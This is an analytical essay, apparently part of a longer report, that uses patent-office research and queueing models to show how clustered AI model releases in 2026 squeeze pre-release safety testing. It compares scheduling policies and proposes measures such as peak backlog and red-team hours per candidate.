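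Research on patents deals better with the problem of hard cases. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who spend about 19 hours on an average application. Each promotion reduces the time an examiner is allotted, so a senior examiner gets roughly half as long as a junior one for the same kind of application. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions, which let them separate the effect of time from differences between strict and lenient examiners.

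After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer rejections and granted more patents. The estimates imply that if all examiners had as much time as the junior ones, the office would grant roughly a fifth fewer patents. Frakes and Wasserman checked the European and Japanese patent offices' decisions on the same inventions and concluded that the extra patents were of below-average quality.

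Promotion changes more than the time allowed, since senior examiners also have more experience and need less approval from a supervisor. But the changes came at the promotions, not gradually over the years between them, so experience is an unlikely explanation. Greater independence is harder to rule out.

*Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020), a later paper by the same authors, found that nearly half of examiners' first substantive reports came just before they were due. The main harm from this rushed work was delay, because applications needed more revision in later rounds. A safety team that hurried its first tests could likewise have to spend some of the time it saved on retesting.

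A patent examiner must grant a patent unless they find a reason to refuse it, so examiners with less time to look grant more patents. A developer that releases every model in which its testers find no serious fault follows the same rule, so it should expect to release more models when testers have less time.

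## Why averages fail when releases come in bursts

The hours that testers can give one model depend partly on what else arrives that month. An average spreads the year's models evenly over the year's working time, but companies often release them in bursts, several close together and then a quiet period, so a team with enough hours over the year can still leave a model untested.

### Four launches in ten days

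Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and the last, Gemini 4 Neon, followed on 18 November.

The last ten days were the busiest. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and Google published *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) on 12 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026). Google released Neon the next day.

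That makes six product names but only five models to test, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Testers can measure the shared model's dangerous capabilities once, but they have two sets of safeguards to attack.

An earlier cluster came at the end of September. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, noted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both appeared within a few days of Google's announcement. He also found it hard to think of a week without new models. That is a reason for caution, because when launches are this frequent, some will fall close together by chance. If the three companies launched at random, about once a week between them, any given ten-day period would have about a 6 per cent chance of containing four or more launches, so one such period in a few months would not be surprising.

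Releases are also likely to cluster more than chance would produce, partly because companies respond to their rivals. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Google can't have built Neon in the day after GPT-6.2 came out, but a company with a nearly finished model can choose when to release it. A conference could also cause clustering if a company wants several products ready for it.

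Governments can also cause releases to bunch. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, and put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. If officials hold several models and clear them in the same week, the companies may well release them all that week.

Release dates are an imperfect guide to the testers' workload, because the queue depends on when candidate models are ready for testing. Two models released on the same day may have reached the testers a month apart. But if testing must finish by the release date, the work on both is still due at the same time.

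### The same load in a burst

This example returns to the 600-hour team, with a candidate arriving every two weeks on average. Every evaluation now takes exactly 800 hours, or 1.33 weeks. Only the arrival pattern changes, so the team is busy two-thirds of the time whatever the schedule.

| Arrival pattern | Average weeks in system | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate every two weeks | 1.3 | 1.3 |
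| Random, averaging one every two weeks | 2.7 | no fixed limit |
| Four together every eight weeks | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Four together at random, every eight weeks on average | 8.7 | no fixed limit |

When four candidates arrive together and the team tests them one at a time, it finishes them after 1.33, 2.67, 4 and 5.33 weeks, an average of 3.33. It then has nothing to test for 2.67 weeks. If bursts arrive at random times, one may arrive before the team has finished the last, which adds an average delay of 5.3 weeks before the team starts on each burst.

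Kingman's approximation overestimates the average for the regular bursts. The gaps between arrivals are zero, zero, zero and eight weeks, so Ca² is 3 and the predicted average is 5.3 weeks, while the actual average is 3.3. The approximation treats the gaps as independent, which would sometimes produce bursts of eight or ten candidates, but on this schedule a quiet period always follows the fourth candidate.

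### The burst under each policy

Now suppose the developer wants to release all four candidates four weeks after they arrive. The candidates need 3,200 hours of testing, but the team can supply only 2,400 by then. The table compares the results of different policies. Its last column gives the average chance of finding a flaw that takes a mean of 500 red-team hours to find, using the simple discovery curve.

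| Policy | Tester hours per candidate | Last release | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, tested in turn | 800 for three, none for the fourth | Week 4 | 60% |
| Fixed date, time shared equally | 600 | Week 4 | 70% |
| Date moves, tested in turn | 800 | Week 5.3 | 80% |
| Software does half the work equally well | 400 | Week 2.7 | 80% |
| Testers do half the work and skip the rest | 400 | Week 2.7 | 55% |
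| Work starts two weeks early, all of it stays valid | 800 | Week 3.3 | 80% |
| Work starts two weeks early, half stays valid, fixed date | 750 that count | Week 4 | 78% |

With a fixed date and evenly spaced candidates, the same team could give each candidate up to 1,200 hours, but in the burst it can give each only 600. The team's other 2,400 hours fall in weeks five to eight, after the developer has released everything.

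Sharing the time does better than testing in turn because testers are more likely to find the flaw in their first hours on a candidate than in their last. Taking 200 hours from each of three candidates lowers the chance of finding the flaw in each from 80 to 70 per cent, but raises the chance for the fourth from zero to 70 per cent. For a much harder flaw, which takes 5,000 hours on average to find, the two methods are almost equal, at about 11 per cent each. Sharing does worse if testers need 500 hours of preparation on each candidate and then 300 more on average to find the flaw. They would then find it 28 per cent of the time by sharing and 47 per cent by testing in turn.

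Testing in turn also makes it clear which candidate has had no tests, so the developer can hold that one back and release the three that have had full evaluations. If testers divide their hours equally, all four evaluations are three-quarters complete, and it is easier to release all four and overlook the missing quarter.

If the date can move, sharing time among the candidates loses its main advantage. The team would finish all four together after 5.3 weeks, whereas testing in turn finishes three of them sooner and the fourth no later. The developer needs to decide before testing starts whether the date is fixed. Otherwise, the team might share its time for four weeks and then get an extension, having delayed three candidates unnecessarily, or test in turn expecting an extension it doesn't get and leave the fourth untested.

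The release dates have to move less than the total shortage suggests. Three candidates can still go out within four weeks, and the fourth is nine days late. To finish all four in time without moving any dates, the developer would need 800 hours a week, which means 20 testers instead of 15, and those testers would have no candidate to test half the time.

A compulsory wait before release would help the testers here if it were long enough. With a 14-day wait, the team could have given each candidate only 300 hours, with a 45 per cent chance of finding the flaw. With a 60-day wait, it would have finished testing all four with three weeks to spare. A long wait lets the team keep testing through the quiet weeks after a burst, which it can't do when the release date is four weeks away.

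Faster tests let the team finish the whole burst before the deadline, if the software finds what the testers would have found. If the developer halves the testing time for each candidate without such software, the chance of finding the flaw drops to 55 per cent, lower than with equal sharing under the fixed date. The team would then be idle from week 2.7 to week 4. It could spend those 800 hours on the same four candidates, which would bring each back to 600 hours of testing and a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw.

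Starting early looks better in a burst than it did with a steady stream of candidates. Suppose the team spends the two weeks before the burst on early checkpoints, 300 hours on each. If all the results stay valid, 2,000 hours remain and the team finishes in 3.3 weeks. It can meet the four-week date if at least two-thirds of the early work stays valid. When the team was busy most of the time, early work that expired lengthened the queue. In this schedule the testers would otherwise have had no candidate to test in those two weeks, so even if every early result expires, they are no worse off than if they had waited. The developer does have to know that a burst is coming and have early checkpoints ready.

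### Evaluators who serve several developers

Internal testers have to deal only with their own company's bursts. Outside evaluators who work with several developers receive all of them.

Suppose three developers each send one 800-hour candidate every six weeks to the same evaluators, who can work 600 hours a week. If the developers submit two weeks apart, each candidate takes 1.3 weeks. If all three submit on the same day, the average doubles to 2.7 weeks and the last candidate takes four. Each developer still submits every six weeks in both cases, so none of them could find the cause of the delay in its own records. If the five models of November 2026 had gone to these evaluators on one day, at 800 hours each, the last would have taken 6.7 weeks.

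The US government's testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in this position. (By November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier partnerships.

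The total of 40 may include tests done after release, and nobody can tell from it how many models the centre was testing at once. In July 2026, Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million and reported that Britain's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, which makes it even harder for outsiders to find out how long each one took.

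Governments can also put evaluators in sequence. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said this was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed the request.

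Such a request can delay testing in a burst. Suppose two evaluators each have 600 hours a week, and each runs its own 800-hour test on every candidate. If both start when the four candidates arrive, each finishes three by week four. If the second evaluator must wait for the first to finish testing each candidate, it starts after 1.33 weeks and finishes the four after 2.67, 4, 5.33 and 6.67 weeks, so it completes only two by a four-week deadline.

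The second evaluator's records would look excellent because no candidate waits there. Each one arrives exactly as the evaluator finishes the last. All the waiting happens at the first evaluator, and the second runs out of time. If the first evaluator shares its time equally among the four candidates, the second gets none until week 5.3 and can't test anything before release.

A fixed holding period, by contrast, would delay a burst without spreading it out. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that a US executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. If the government kept each of the four candidates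 for the full 30 days, and other evaluators had to wait until then, all four would still reach those evaluators together, but 4.3 weeks later, and the last candidate would take 9.6 weeks in all. Outside evaluators would have trouble planning for this. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Running the evaluations in parallel is quicker, but a government may have good reasons to go first, such as repairing its own systems before more people have access to a dangerous model. It could shorten the delay by passing each candidate to the next evaluator as soon as it finished testing that candidate, instead of waiting for the full period to end or for the whole group to be tested.

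### Little's law in a busy period

Little's law still holds for the burst. In the eight weeks between one group's arrival and the next, the four candidates spend a total of 13.33 weeks in the system, which is an average of 1.67 candidates at a time. This equals the arrival rate of 0.5 candidates per week multiplied by the average time in the system of 3.33 weeks. The result is exact because the period starts and ends with an empty queue. However, the actual number of candidates in the system falls from four at the start of each cycle to none for the last third of it.

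A report that closes in the middle of a burst needs a correction. Suppose it covers nine weeks, which include one whole burst and the first week of the next. Eight candidates have arrived and have spent a total of 17.33 candidate-weeks in the system so far. Dividing the average number present by the arrival rate gives 17.33/8 = 2.2 weeks, although every group of four averages 3.3. The result is too low because the four new candidates count as arrivals but have each contributed only one week of their time in the system.

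The correction comes from counting the area under the line again. Let N candidates arrive during a period of T weeks, and let A be all the candidate-weeks that fall inside it. Some of that time may belong to candidates who were there before the period began. Call this A₀. Let A₁ be the time that candidates still present at the end will spend in the system afterwards. The full time of the N arrivals is then A − A₀ + A₁. Since A = LT and N = λT, dividing by N gives

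W = L/λ + (A₁ − A₀)/N.

In the nine-week report, A₀ is zero. The four unfinished candidates have 0.33, 1.67, 3 and 4.33 weeks left, so A₁ is their sum, 9.33. The correction is 9.33/8, or 1.17 weeks, which raises 2.17 weeks back to 3.33.

The team can't know A₁ for certain on the day the report closes, but it can estimate it by dividing the hours of work left on each candidate, and on those ahead of it, by 600. The correction also disappears if the period covers exactly one cycle. For example, an eight-week report that starts two weeks after a burst begins with six candidate-weeks left from the old group and ends with six left from the new one, which cancel out.

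Over a long period the correction becomes negligible, as long as the backlog stays within some limit. If the backlog grows from one burst to the next, A₁ grows with it and there may be no long-run average. Little's law with the correction still holds for any completed period, but while the backlog is growing, last year's W is a poor estimate of next year's.

### Tracking the backlog week by week

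A running total of unfinished work avoids the need for a long-run average. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses one to study patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI makes it easier to submit more and longer documents. One of its examples is a burst in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November.

Let Q(t) be the hours of work outstanding at the start of week t, X(t) the hours of new work that arrive that week, and H the team's capacity. Then

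Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + X(t) − H).

The team adds the new work to its current workload, subtracts the work it can do, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Lindley's recursion has the same form but tracks the wait of each successive candidate. Naito's version tracks the team's workload over calendar time, and a manager can run it on a planned release schedule before any of the candidates exist.

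For the 600-hour team, it gives the following backlogs.

| Hours outstanding at the end of week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate every two weeks | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Four candidates in week 1 | 2,600 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the release date is fixed, the fourth candidate is released without its test, which makes up the 800 hours outstanding at the end of week four. The recursion counts those hours as outstanding even if the team drops the test after the release.

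Naito proves that if new work never exceeds capacity by more than a certain number of hours over any run of consecutive weeks, the backlog can't exceed its starting value plus that number. In the example, the number is 2,600 hours, which comes from the first week alone.

If the team tests candidates in order of arrival, the last candidate's time in system is the hours outstanding, including its own, divided by the team's 600 hours a week. To finish every candidate within four weeks of submission, the developer must therefore schedule submissions so that the total never exceeds 600 × 4 = 2,400 hours. It could submit three candidates at once and the fourth 1.33 weeks later, moving the fourth's release date back by the same amount. The team would then meet the four-week limit for each candidate without adding staff or shortening tests.

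### When demand keeps growing

Spreading out submissions can't help for ever if the total work keeps growing. Naito shows that work growing at a compound rate eventually exceeds any fixed capacity, and any capacity that grows by a constant amount each year. Suppose the work grows by a fraction g a year and the team starts with s times the capacity it needs. With fixed capacity, the work overtakes it after

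t = ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years.

The 600-hour team receives 400 hours of work a week, so s is 1.5. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, the team can keep up on average for about a year and a half. The work would grow that fast if, each year, developers submitted 15 per cent more candidates and each test needed 13 per cent more hours.

Adding staff postpones the problem by less than one might expect. Doubling the team adds 2.6 years, as does halving the work in every test. By Naito's calculation, even permanently cutting the work by 95 per cent adds only 11.4 years at this growth rate. Hiring three more testers every year would extend the original year and a half to about 3.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15 per cent would extend it to 2.9 years without hiring anyone.

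When releases come in bursts, tests start missing their dates well before the average workload reaches the team's capacity. With one burst every eight weeks, the team can keep up on average until each burst brings 4,800 hours of work, but some tests miss a four-week date once a burst brings more than 2,400. At 30 per cent annual growth, the work takes 2.6 years to double from 2,400 to 4,800 hours, and a manager who waited for utilisation to reach 100 per cent would ignore unfinished tests for all that time.

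Naito limits the argument to places where anyone can submit work and people must do the reviewing, so applying the result to AI testing takes some care. A developer decides how many candidates its own testers receive and can submit fewer. Outside evaluators have less control, though they deal with a small number of companies and can refuse work. Testing capacity might also grow at a compound rate. If better software increased the team's capacity by 30 per cent a year, the work would never overtake it. This is the strongest reply from supporters of faster tests, but it requires automation to keep improving every year, because a single improvement only delays the point when work exceeds capacity.

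If demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the team can keep its backlog within bounds only by fully testing a shrinking share of candidates. If demand grows by 30 per cent a year, that share must fall by about 23 per cent a year once the team is at capacity. Naito argues that an explicit limit at least replaces a hidden decline in quality with a choice about what to admit, which people can examine and dispute. A developer could choose which updates get a full evaluation instead of letting every evaluation become slightly less thorough.

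### What to measure instead

To find out whether its testers can cope with its release schedule, a developer should record the peak backlog, the testing hours each candidate receives, and the share of tests unfinished at release. The table compares these measures with utilisation for the 600-hour team, with a fixed four-week date.

| Measure | Evenly spaced | Burst, tested in turn | Burst, time shared |
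|---|---|---|---|
| Work requested, as a share of capacity | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Peak backlog, in hours | 800 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Average hours per candidate | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Fewest hours for any candidate | 800 | 0 | 600 |
| Share of tests unfinished at release | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The peak backlog gives the earliest warning, because the team can calculate it on the day the candidates arrive. Any total above 2,400 hours means some work will be unfinished in four weeks. The backlog should be measured in hours, because four small updates may take less work than one new flagship model. Evaluators who serve several developers could publish their peak backlogs without naming any company or model, so that developers with flexible schedules could avoid the busiest weeks.

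Red-team hours have to be listed for each candidate, because an average of 600 is the same whether every candidate got 600 hours or one got none. The share of unfinished tests instead overstates the advantage of testing candidates one at a time. It makes this look four times as good as splitting the hours among them, although the team did the same 2,400 hours of work and was less likely to find the flaw.

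A developer can also lower the unfinished share by planning less testing. If it cuts the planned evaluation from 800 hours to 600 when a burst arrives, the unfinished share under equal sharing drops from 100 per cent to zero and nothing else changes. Testers should therefore record the planned hours before they know what else will arrive, and count any later cut as unfinished work.
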